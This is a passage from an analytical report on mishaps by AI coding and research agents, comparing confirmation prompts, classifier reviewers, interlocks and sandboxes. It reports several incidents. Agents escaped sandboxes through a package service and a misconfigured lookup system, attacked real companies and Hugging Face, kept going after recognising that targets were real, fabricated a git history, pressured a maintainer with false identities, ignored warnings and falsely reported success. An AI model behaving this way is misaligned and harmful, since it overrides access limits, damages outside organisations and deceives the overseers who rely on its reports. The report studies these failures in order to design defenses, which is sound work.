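| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The first approval column shows what happens if the 3 percent of prompts that Claude Code users reject are no more dangerous than the rest. Anthropic's testers did better than that on average, but after 50 prompts they caught only about 5 percent of the dangerous ones, barely more than the 3 percent they would have caught by rejecting prompts at random.

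Even at the lowest rate, 1 harmful request in 10,000, a company with 50 such developers would get about ten harmful requests a month, and its developers would approve eight or nine of them.

Asking for confirmation less often would help only a little. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of the tool calls made through its public API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls a day and asked only about the irreversible ones would produce eight prompts a day. But if the experiment is a guide, even a fresh reader would approve about five in six dangerous commands, so the prompt would also have to make the danger obvious.

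### A classifier in place of the person

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that answers most approval requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits inside the project go ahead without review. For other actions, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower check reconsiders whatever the filter flags. OpenAI's Auto-review judges only actions that would leave the sandbox, and 9,280 of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside it.

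The published error rates come from quite different tests.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | |
| Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | |
| Anthropic | The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | |
| Anthropic | 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | | 0.4% |
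| OpenAI | Synthetic cases of an overeager agent | 9.7% | |
| OpenAI | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | |
| OpenAI | Real requests to leave the sandbox | | 0.9% |

The 17 percent is the most relevant figure for accidents because it comes from actions agents actually attempted. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. OpenAI's 0.9 percent counts a denial as a mistake if a user had approved the request. People approve requests readily, so some of those denials may have been right.

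In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The company says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

The design in Anthropic's engineering post has another gap. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose, which could mislead it, or the tools' outputs, which could contain planted instructions. This makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also keeps out warnings in files the agent has read. In the Replit replay, the classifier would receive a request to fix a search and the command `make test`, but not the README's statement that the tests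 share the production database, so it would probably approve the command. Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the target, such as whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work that a git command could discard.

Even so, the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic also had a strong interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

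A test of prompt injection that Anthropic commissioned looks better for auto mode than it should. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in it. But without auto mode, the average success rate against the latest models was already only 0.09 percent, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19 percent of the time with full access and 5.8 percent with Auto-review, a much clearer benefit from a reviewer. (OpenAI has since released a new version.)

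A reviewing model can also miss the same errors as the agent. The Therac-25 had a similar weakness, because its software had to catch its own errors. Vyskočil and colleagues argue that if someone can trick one agent, they may be able to trick two. Both models could also fail without an attacker. Both products that Wang and colleagues tested deleted the iCloud originals after copying empty placeholders, and a second model might well have approved the deletion for the same reason.

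Trębacz and colleagues say that people and AI attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped, and that they don't expect such systems to give deterministic guarantees. An automated reviewer is more consistent than an inattentive person but still makes mistakes, so it isn't an interlock, and users may let their agents attempt more because of it. After a refusal, Claude Code tells the agent not to look for a way around the block, but this is only an instruction. As a firmer limit, it goes back to asking a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

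### Interlocks that act outside the model

An interlock for an agent belongs in the service that carries out the action, or at least in a program that the agent can't change. The table lists four common kinds. The mishaps in the third column are inferred from how each kind works, not from measured results.

| Interlock | What it prevents | Mishaps it reaches | Who can turn it off |
|---|---|---|---|
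| Deletion protection | Deletion of a marked database, disk or server | Wrong target, goal overreach, instruction disregard, planted instructions and failed recovery, if they end in that deletion | Anyone whose credentials can change the setting, possibly including the agent |
| Delayed deletion | Permanent loss before a waiting period ends | The same mishaps, if somebody notices in time | The service provider, or any user whom it allows to skip the wait |
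| Spending cap | Payments or charges above a limit | Unchecked authority; a wrong amount; planted instructions to pay | The owner or administrator of the account |
| Required check | A merge, release or tool call before it meets a condition | Unchecked authority; altered components; instruction disregard, if somebody turns the rule into a check | An administrator, or anyone with permission to skip the check |

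Deletion protection would have blocked the removal of the DataTalks.Club database but, like Railway's delay, it doesn't cover rows deleted inside a database. An agent trying to finish a clean-up could also treat the refusal as an error to fix and switch the protection off, unless its credentials don't allow it to change the setting.

Delayed deletion, which Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS incident, doesn't require anyone to mark important objects in advance. A delay can also protect records that an agent overwrites. IT Brew describes a cleaning-service client whose agent processes job-completion forms and might replace a good record with a bad one. A consultant added a buffer that holds new records, and an employee is notified and can undo mistakes. This depends on the employee paying attention to the notice, but the old record isn't lost as soon as the agent acts.

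A spending cap can stop an oversized payment without identifying the error behind it. A $1,000 limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 transfer, whatever unit the agent had confused. It wouldn't stop a $900 payment to the wrong person, and if it applied only to single payments, an agent could still send $441,000 in 441 payments of $1,000. The cap therefore also needs a daily or monthly limit. A budget alert that only emails the owner doesn't cap spending, because the charges continue until somebody reads the email.

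Required checks can stop the widest range of mishaps, because the condition can be almost anything a program can test. For example, a setting can enforce a code freeze by rejecting every change until a named person lifts it. The approval by hash that Wang and colleagues tested blocks any tool whose description has changed until the user approves it again. A repository that accepts code only after its own tests pass also limits the damage when an agent falsely reports that the tests passed, because the report doesn't affect whether the code is accepted.

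The agent must not be able to skip the check. In a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. The check was only a default setting; if the server receiving the deployment had enforced it, the agent could not have used that option to skip it.

Confirmation prompts are usually much easier to disable than interlocks. A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke, although administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. OpenAI lets companies and individual users customise the policy that Auto-review applies. An interlock can be just as easy to disable if the agent or its user holds the administrator's password. Giving the password to somebody who isn't working on the task is safer, but urgent repairs may then have to wait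 for that person. During an outage at night, a company may give the password to the engineer on duty, and a tired engineer can disable an interlock as carelessly as they approve a prompt.

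## Sandboxes in products and in the test incidents of 2026

A sandbox doesn't rely on anyone's decisions while the agent works, so a tired engineer can't weaken it by approving a prompt without reading it. But somebody has to set the boundary correctly beforehand and check that no service provides a way around it. AI companies failed at both in their own tests in 2026, and agents broke into the systems of at least four outside organisations.

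### What a sandbox restricts and what it leaves open

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, network connections, processes and credentials. For example, when a coding agent is fixing a website, the sandbox might let it only change files in the project folder and connect to the site where programmers publish packages. Programs the agent runs then can't read the user's letters, contact other addresses or interfere with the user's browser. Credentials are usually protected only by these other limits, as when a key is in a folder the agent can't open. The agent can still use a key that somebody has left in the project folder.

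Sandboxes also differ in strength. A light one relies on the computer's operating system to block forbidden requests. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer, so a program that takes it over still has to break out of it to reach the real one.

A sandbox does not protect anything inside its boundary from the agent. The agent can still delete the project it is supposed to fix, and the iCloud deletion happened entirely within the folder the user had asked the agent to tidy.

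A sandbox also leaves exposed every service that the task needs. One of OpenAI's agents got into health portals run by the Australian government, which began investigating in September 2026. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the case with a browser that held a saved sign-in. Agents used the sign-in to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and never did so in 30 control sessions. A sandbox that allowed the portal's address would not have stopped them, because they would have been using a valid sign-in over a permitted connection.

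### Fewer prompts in coding products

Coding products use sandboxes partly to reduce permission prompts. If a command can't affect anything outside the project, the harness can run it without asking. Claude Code does this for shell commands, and OpenAI's Codex asks for approval when an action would leave the sandbox.

In the snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, about 93 percent of actions stayed inside the sandbox and so needed no approval. The sandbox probably prevented fewer approval prompts than this figure suggests, because most products allow harmless steps, such as reading a file, without approval even without a sandbox.

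The remaining prompts are more important to read, because each is about an action that could affect something outside the sandbox. But at that rate, a developer whose agent takes 1,000 actions a day would still get about 70 prompts, and Anthropic's testers missed nearly all dangerous commands after 50 prompts in a session.

Users can also weaken the sandbox themselves. Codex runs allowed commands outside the sandbox, so a broad rule allowing `python` largely removes the protection.

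### What happened to the boundary in each test

The best-documented failures of isolation come from tests and training. They differ a lot in what happened to the network boundary.

| Incident | Internet access the testers intended | State of the boundary | Was hacking the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests and three organisations (from April) | None | Missing by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI's tests and Hugging Face (July) | None, apart from a shared package service | Present, and defeated | Yes |
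| OpenAI's training run (20 September) | None, apart from a stored copy of the web | Present, but misconfigured for one kind of traffic | No |
| The UK AI Security Institute's tests | Open internet | Absent on purpose | Yes |

METR's list of 44 incidents includes other sandbox escapes, but with much less detail about how each boundary failed.

### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

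All six runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the sixth run, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

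None of these models had to bypass any safeguard to get online. Trying to open a public website from the test machines beforehand would probably have revealed the fault. Anthropic concludes that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers want.

That explains the start of each run better than the end. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Only the unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A better network setup would have prevented the harm in all six runs, but it wouldn't have changed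 how Opus 4.7 responds to a real target.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the runs had a working connection, so this figure doesn't show how often Claude attacks real systems when it can. The verdict of operational failure is Anthropic's own, but the company has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

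OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent worked in its own sandbox but could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The service had internet access because it had to download the packages, so every sandbox could reach a machine that was connected to the internet.

The problem started in May 2026, during training on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. It tried to make the package service fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent used the service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that let them make the service send internet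 requests on their behalf.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed some of the activity in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to agents using the package service as a message board, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI then blocked the routes it knew about, removed a password that many agents had shared, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

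By the next day, agents had built a new message board out of folder names and found a different flaw that gave them internet access. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from connecting to the internet directly, so it connected through the package service instead.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the three work for METR and the other for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

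OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they expected the automatic scorer to reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a flag was obtained, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

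Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in total and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that the report has a note wherever something important to their conclusions was removed. Their account of the agents' behaviour is therefore fairly trustworthy. They didn't examine the earlier events in training, for which OpenAI is the only source.

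### The training run of 20 September

After July, OpenAI restricted its agents' network access and monitored their reasoning more widely, but on 20 September an agent still reached the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident at length.

The agent had to use a stored copy of the web to find information about a person who had written a blog post. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it tried other search engines but couldn't reach them. It then guessed that the question came from a public test, downloaded that test's questions from the stored copy and looked for the answer there.

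When that didn't help, the agent began testing its network access. A filter blocked its direct request to a public chatbot, but the system that looks up internet addresses could still contact the outside world, and the agent found a way to send questions to a chatbot through it. Early attempts failed, but after the agent allowed more time for a reply, the chatbot answered that the capital of France is Paris. The agent then sent 18 more questions, of which 14 contained clues from its task and 4 asked for other ways to get onto the web.

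The damage was slight compared with July's, but the response was poor. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff were unsure whether the run should have stopped, and someone ended it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Either this alert didn't count as severe or the staff didn't follow the rule.

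OpenAI had argued in writing that the run was safe, assuming that the agent couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Monitoring did detect the access, but this was of limited use while the run continued. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, Kahn (2026) says the new pause happened because the upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were inadequate.

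### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access in 122 runs of a cyber test. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of those runs (about 8 percent). These actions were not escapes, because the agents had no closed boundary to cross.

OpenAI describes two of the actions, both by GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the agent was looking for a way into the simulated network it was supposed to attack. It reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and it registered accounts with outside services. The institute says a possible cause is that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet.

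A clearer instruction might have helped, as scope statements did in some of the coding tests. The sandbox couldn't replace such an instruction, because it can allow or refuse a connection to a website but generally can't check whether the agent has permission to use the account it signs in with.

### A replay of the message board

Wang and colleagues recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that couldn't finish their tasks asked others for help. They didn't recreate the escape, which depended on flaws in OpenAI's systems.

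Seventy agents ran in separate containers, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Half of them couldn't finish because they lacked a decryption key. According to a note in their workspace, it had gone to another agent by mistake. The configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it. All 35 of these agents read the board, and 11 posted a request for their key, the first 62 seconds after the run began.

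In the control, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. A difference that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

In another run, the researchers added a rule to the prompt against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key still posted. The rule was far too weak to rely on. The result doesn't show that the rule encouraged posting, because the researchers also added a sentence about scoring in that run. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping shared services out of the sandbox.

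The replay provides less evidence about whether agents search for openings. Its agents used a board when their configuration pointed to it and ignored the same board otherwise. OpenAI's agents had no such board and built one out of a service meant for installing software. The coordination in the replay also achieved nothing, because none of the agents that held keys opened the board.

### Configuration faults or agents that search

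These incidents can be read as ordinary engineering mistakes that better isolation would fix. Anthropic left a connection open. OpenAI gave many agents the same password and let their sandboxes reach a service with internet access, and in September it left a gap in its filter. Engineers have known for decades to close unneeded connections and keep untrusted programs away from shared services. OpenAI's repairs are also familiar ones. It has removed the package service from the affected environment, put high-risk code in virtual machines, and added a second layer of network controls that works independently of the sandbox.

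The other reading is that these agents look for ways around restrictions, and so need stronger boundaries than careless programs do. A careless script that can't connect to a website reports an error or tries the same address again. The agent in September tried several routes until one worked. OpenAI describes similar behavior in one of its newer models, which often kept trying when it hit the limits of a sandbox and looked for ways to act outside it. Its earlier models would stop and return to the user.

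The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap, a developer who starts 1,000 runs a year has about a 10 percent chance that at least one will find one. In a test with 20,000 runs, the chance is about 86 percent. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and once one had found a route, it could post it on the message board for the others.

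There are good reasons not to expect the same behaviour from a coding assistant at work. The tasks in the Anthropic and Hugging Face tests called for hacking, and both companies had switched off safeguards that they use in products. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level when it ran with the harness and system prompt of OpenAI's Codex product. However, OpenAI designed this test after the incident, and "could fall" suggests a best case. Wang and colleagues also failed to reproduce three incidents from model evaluations, because no model took a step outside the test that its task didn't call for.

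But the spreadsheet task in May and the search task in September weren't hacking exercises. In both, an agent hit a blocked connection during fairly ordinary work and tried to get around the block. Both incidents happened in training, where a model can learn bad habits. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for completing a task by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch. It had already corrected the reward signal for the September task to penalise this behaviour, but the agent did it anyway.

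The first reading is probably enough for Anthropic's incidents, at least as far as the network is concerned, but not for OpenAI's. OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about in early July, and its agents found others within about a day. Each was an ordinary software flaw, but a team that closes one flaw at a time can't keep up with thousands of agents looking for the next. These agents therefore fit the classical picture of a careless program less well, even if the defences against them are old.

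A light sandbox around the project folder is probably adequate for a developer who mainly worries about a mistyped path. But an agent that keeps trying after a refusal might escape through any service it can reach, including one that exists only to install software. The sandbox then needs a second barrier that holds if the first fails, and a tested automatic stop.

Giving the agent less reason to look for a way out also helps. Nearly all the tasks discussed on OpenAI's message board were ones that no model had solved, so removing impossible tasks would probably have prevented many of the attempts. OpenAI can't find every impossible task in advance, so it is now training its models to report a broken task and stop.

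## Whether the success of ordinary safeguards shows that the failures are classical

Companies have answered most of these incidents with old measures such as separate databases, narrower credentials and extra network barriers. One might infer that the mishaps were ordinary all along, since engineers designed these safeguards for failures they already understood, and the safeguards also stop agent mishaps.

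A company that believes its agents fail like careless scripts will fix the configuration and carry on, but if it thinks the agents look for ways around limits, it will also want to know how far they would go to get around them.

A cause is classical if it also made earlier software or its operators fail, as a wrong path, excessive rights or missing information could. A new cause would be something in how the model chooses its actions that earlier programs lacked, such as a tendency to look for another route after being refused or to hide what it did.

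### The best case for the inference

Every safeguard rests on an assumption about how things go wrong. Engineers separate environments on the assumption that somebody will eventually run a command in the wrong place, and they apply least privilege on the assumption that a program may misuse any right it holds. The people who devised these measures didn't have language models in mind. If agents failed in a fundamentally different way, we would expect the measures to miss many of their mishaps, so each success is a test that the old assumptions passed but could have failed. Explaining mishaps by known causes is also simpler than adding a new one.

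Amazon argues along these lines about the Kiro outage. It blames a misconfigured role and says the same issue "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not)". It also presents the outage as the kind of incident it has long used its review process, Correction of Error, to learn from. The implied test is whether a person or a script with the same role could have caused the same outage.

An engineer with the same misconfigured role could also have caused the outage, but that doesn't show how likely it was. Suppose an engineer would choose to delete the environment, as Kiro reportedly did, in one such task out of 1,000, and Kiro in one out of ten. The role would be equally misconfigured in both cases, but giving the task to Kiro would make the outage 100 times as likely. Nobody outside Amazon knows the real figures.

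Wang and colleagues attribute the harm in their replays to "ordinary reasons", for example that the agent had no information about the hazard. They removed the hazard and measured the difference, which is better evidence for this than counting what safeguards stopped. But "ordinary" mainly describes what the agent ran into, and doesn't explain why the model kept taking the harmful step in some sessions even after a warning.

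The broadest version comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs. Their methods include least privilege, fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a threshold. They call the control techniques of cybersecurity and neighbouring fields "equally applicable to AI". They consider deception by a model "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning one that further research might show to be zero.

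However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a system may act against its user's intent. They argue that the main defences lie outside the model and are largely the same ones that protect against deliberate misuse. Their argument needs these safeguards to work whatever the cause of a failure, and they don't infer from the safeguards' success that the cause is familiar.

The security industry comes closer to inferring from the success of ordinary safeguards alone that the failures are classical. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable, interviewed in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), says the word shifts blame "away from poor engineering". Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* makes a similar diagnosis in its title. Both companies sell security products, so they benefit if customers see these incidents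 as security problems.

Montel also says that a misbehaving agent is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, through a shortcut its developers failed to anticipate. Narayanan and Kapoor define *misalignment* very similarly, as a system working as designed when the design doesn't match what people intended. Much of the argument over "rogue" agents is therefore between people who would describe the agent's behaviour in much the same way but disagree about who deserves the blame.

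### Why a barrier reveals little about the cause

An ordinary safeguard, such as an access restriction, can block a harmful action whether an AI agent attempts it by accident or on purpose. If the safeguard works, its operator can't tell from that success alone which kind of failure it prevented.

Several of the most useful safeguards for agents block a harmful action regardless of its cause. A safeguard that covers more causes is more useful, but its success is weaker evidence of which cause was at work.

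The history of computing offers an example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe internet worms as an entirely new class of attack. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. The defence came from better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching, and payments to people who reported flaws. The essay uses this to argue against drastic restrictions on AI and is mostly about misuse, but it also shows that fairly ordinary engineering can contain a new kind of failure. (The example isn't perfect, because some of these measures developed in response to the attacks.)

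### Diagnosis by treatment

Doctors call this kind of reasoning *ex juvantibus*, Latin for "from what helps". A doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis treats the suspected disease and takes recovery as evidence that the patient had it. This works well if the treatment helps with only one condition. Naloxone reverses the effects of opioids and does little else, so if an unconscious patient wakes up within minutes of an injection, opioids were very probably the cause.

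Diagnosing a condition by which treatment works is unreliable if the treatment helps with several conditions. Nitroglycerin relieves chest pain caused by narrowed heart arteries, and doctors long took relief as a sign of heart disease. But the drug also relaxes the muscle of the esophagus, so it can relieve pain from a spasm there. Patients may also get better after a treatment that did nothing, as when someone takes antibiotics for a cold. And if a patient receives three drugs at once, the doctor may not know which one helped.

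All of these errors can also arise in judging safeguards for agents. A narrow credential, like nitroglycerin, works against several causes. Many of the replays by Wang and colleagues led to no harm even without a safeguard, so any safeguard tested on them would have appeared to work. Companies also tend to change several things at once after an incident, as Replit and OpenAI did, so if no further incident follows, it is hard to credit any single change.

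A warning that names the hazard adds information without blocking any action, so it should mainly help an agent that lacked that information. Warnings are poor protection because an agent can ignore them, but their success is better evidence about the cause of a failure than the success of a narrow credential is.

### How much a success is worth

The strength of this evidence can be expressed as a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable an observation is under two explanations:

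odds after = odds before × Pr[safeguard holds | classical cause] / Pr[safeguard holds | new cause]

Suppose a safeguard holds in 95 percent of cases if the cause is classical and in 90 percent if it is new. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either rate. One success then favors the classical explanation by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the classical one from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

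With these rates, 20 independent successes in a row would favour the classical explanation by about 3 to 1. But 20 successes of one safeguard with one model are hardly independent, and the 3 to 1 figure depends on the gap between the two rates. If the safeguard held in 95 percent of cases under both explanations, no number of successes would favour either one.

An observation is far stronger evidence when the two explanations give it different probabilities. If a warning stopped the harmful step in 90 percent of cases where the agent lacked information and 20 percent of cases where it had the information (again, invented numbers), a single success would favour the missing-information explanation by 4.5 to 1.

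### When a safeguard fails

With the same illustrative rates, a safeguard fails in 5 percent of cases when the cause is classical and 10 percent when it is new. A failure is therefore evidence for a new cause, with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, and looks much more informative than a success.

But people also misconfigure safeguards, which is a thoroughly classical cause of failure. Suppose they misconfigure one safeguard in five, and a misconfigured safeguard always fails. The overall failure rates become 24 percent without the new cause and 28 percent with it, so a failure favours the new cause by only about 1.2 to 1. Similarly, when an antibiotic doesn't work, the doctor may have diagnosed the wrong disease, or the patient may have stopped taking the pills.

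The security failures at OpenAI fit this objection well. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that critics asked why the company didn't have better security and monitoring, and why it didn't stop the tests after it found the agents' message board. Such lapses would have been dangerous with any untrusted program.

However, any safeguard failure can be blamed on misconfiguration, because once something has got through a barrier, it is always possible to say that somebody should have closed the gap. If every success shows that the cause is classical and every failure shows that people set the safeguard up wrongly, no evidence could count against the classical reading. Misconfiguration is also an incomplete explanation. An unpatched flaw explains how OpenAI's agents got out in July, but not why they went looking for another flaw after the company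 had closed the first ones.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

For judging whether a failure is classical, four observations are more useful than whether a safeguard held. The table gives rough expectations, and a single case can differ from them for other reasons.

| Observation | If the cause is classical | If the cause is new |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does after a refusal | Stops, reports an error or repeats the attempt | Looks for another route |
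| What it does after a warning that names the hazard | Avoids the harmful step | Often takes it anyway |
| Whether harm follows the environment or the model | Different models do similar harm in the same environment | Harm varies with the model |
| What it reports afterwards | The truth, or an honest mistake | A false account that hides the harm |

#### After a refusal

When agents are blocked, they look for a way around the obstacle in some settings and stop in others. After a failed login, the PocketOS agent turned to a token in an unrelated file, and in September OpenAI's agent tried one connection after another until it reached a chatbot. Al Hasan and Biswas found that agents that couldn't complete a task often changed the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success when they should have halted. In the replay of Replit's code freeze, however, both Codex CLI and Claude Code stopped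 to ask permission.

These agents found routes that nobody had listed for them, unlike older software such as a mail program that switches to a backup server its programmer specified. The behaviour is much less new when compared with that of people. An employee who can't open a file may borrow a colleague's password, and security teams have long planned for insiders who misuse their access. According to The New Indian Express' *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued for treating AI systems with access to sensitive data as potential insiders.

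So whether this observation points to a new kind of failure depends on whether agents are compared with programs or with staff. Searching for another route is new behavior for a program, but employees have long done it. The comparison with staff is also limited, because few companies have 1,200 insiders who work around the clock and share every discovery.

#### After a warning

The results depend on the model. The table breaks down the sessions in which Wang and colleagues changed the text just before the harmful step and had the model choose again. Some sessions count in more than one row, and others in none.

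| Harmful sessions | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 | DeepSeek-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total examined | 34 | 42 | 34 | 49 | 49 |
| A warning at least halved the harm, whether it came early or late | 16 | 7 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Removing the task's request or pressure at least halved the harm | 15 | 17 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| The model usually took the step and no change halved the harm | 0 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 22 |

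For the two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missing information and the wording of the task account for much of the harm, and only 5 of 110 sessions are in the last row. That fits the classical reading well. But for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 22 of 49 sessions are in the last row. The models' sessions come from partly different replays, so the columns don't rank the models fairly. Ignoring a warning also isn't peculiar to models, since people do it too.

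In the separate tests that changed the whole task, removing pressure cut harm to 16 percent of sessions for GPT-5.6-sol, while the unchanged tasks led to harm at least 85 percent of the time. People also cut corners under pressure, so this result also supports the classical reading, at least if agents are being compared with staff.

#### Environment or model

In the replays, harm depended far more on the task and environment than on the model, much as all sorts of drivers crash at a badly designed road junction. This seems to strongly support the classical reading.

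But a small difference between models doesn't show that the cause lies outside them. If everyone smoked the same number of cigarettes, smoking would explain none of the differences in who gets lung cancer, though it would still cause most of the cases. The five models are all language models with broadly similar training, so they may share a tendency that earlier software lacked.

The differences between models also depended on the type of failure. In replays of wrong targets, all five models caused harm at nearly the same rate. In replays where the agent broke an explicit rule, the two OpenAI models never caused harm, while the other three did so in 23 to 30 percent of sessions. With planted instructions, the rate ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 28 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wrong targets therefore seem to be a property of the environment, while obedience to the user depends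 much more on the model. Only eight replays involved broken rules, so the exact rates for that group are uncertain.

Wang and colleagues didn't run the same replays with human engineers. Doing so would test Amazon's claim directly. If people ran `make test` against the shared database as often as the agents did, it would be hard to blame the failures on anything peculiar to language models.

#### Concealment

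Concealment is the hardest of the four to explain as a classical failure. In one of Al Hasan and Biswas's cases, an agent fabricated a git history to hide its errors. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, according to the Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some agents in OpenAI's July tests explored ways to alter or hide parts of their activity.

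Programs have hidden what they were doing before. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) cites the Morris worm, which a Cornell student released in 1988. The worm erased traces of its activity and imitated ordinary scripts because the student had programmed it to, whereas nobody appears to have told the coding agent to invent a git history.

The counts are weaker evidence than the cases. METR often found deception alongside overreach, but it selected incidents for deliberate misbehaviour. It also relied on Claude Opus 4.7 to place each incident within its severity tier, and seven of the incidents involved that model. Anyone who checked the logs could detect the concealment METR found fairly easily. Many false reports, perhaps including the Replit agent's claim about rollback, don't involve concealment.

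### Old hazards with a new trigger

Because the answers differ from one kind of mishap to another, an intermediate view is attractive, namely that something new is setting off old hazards.

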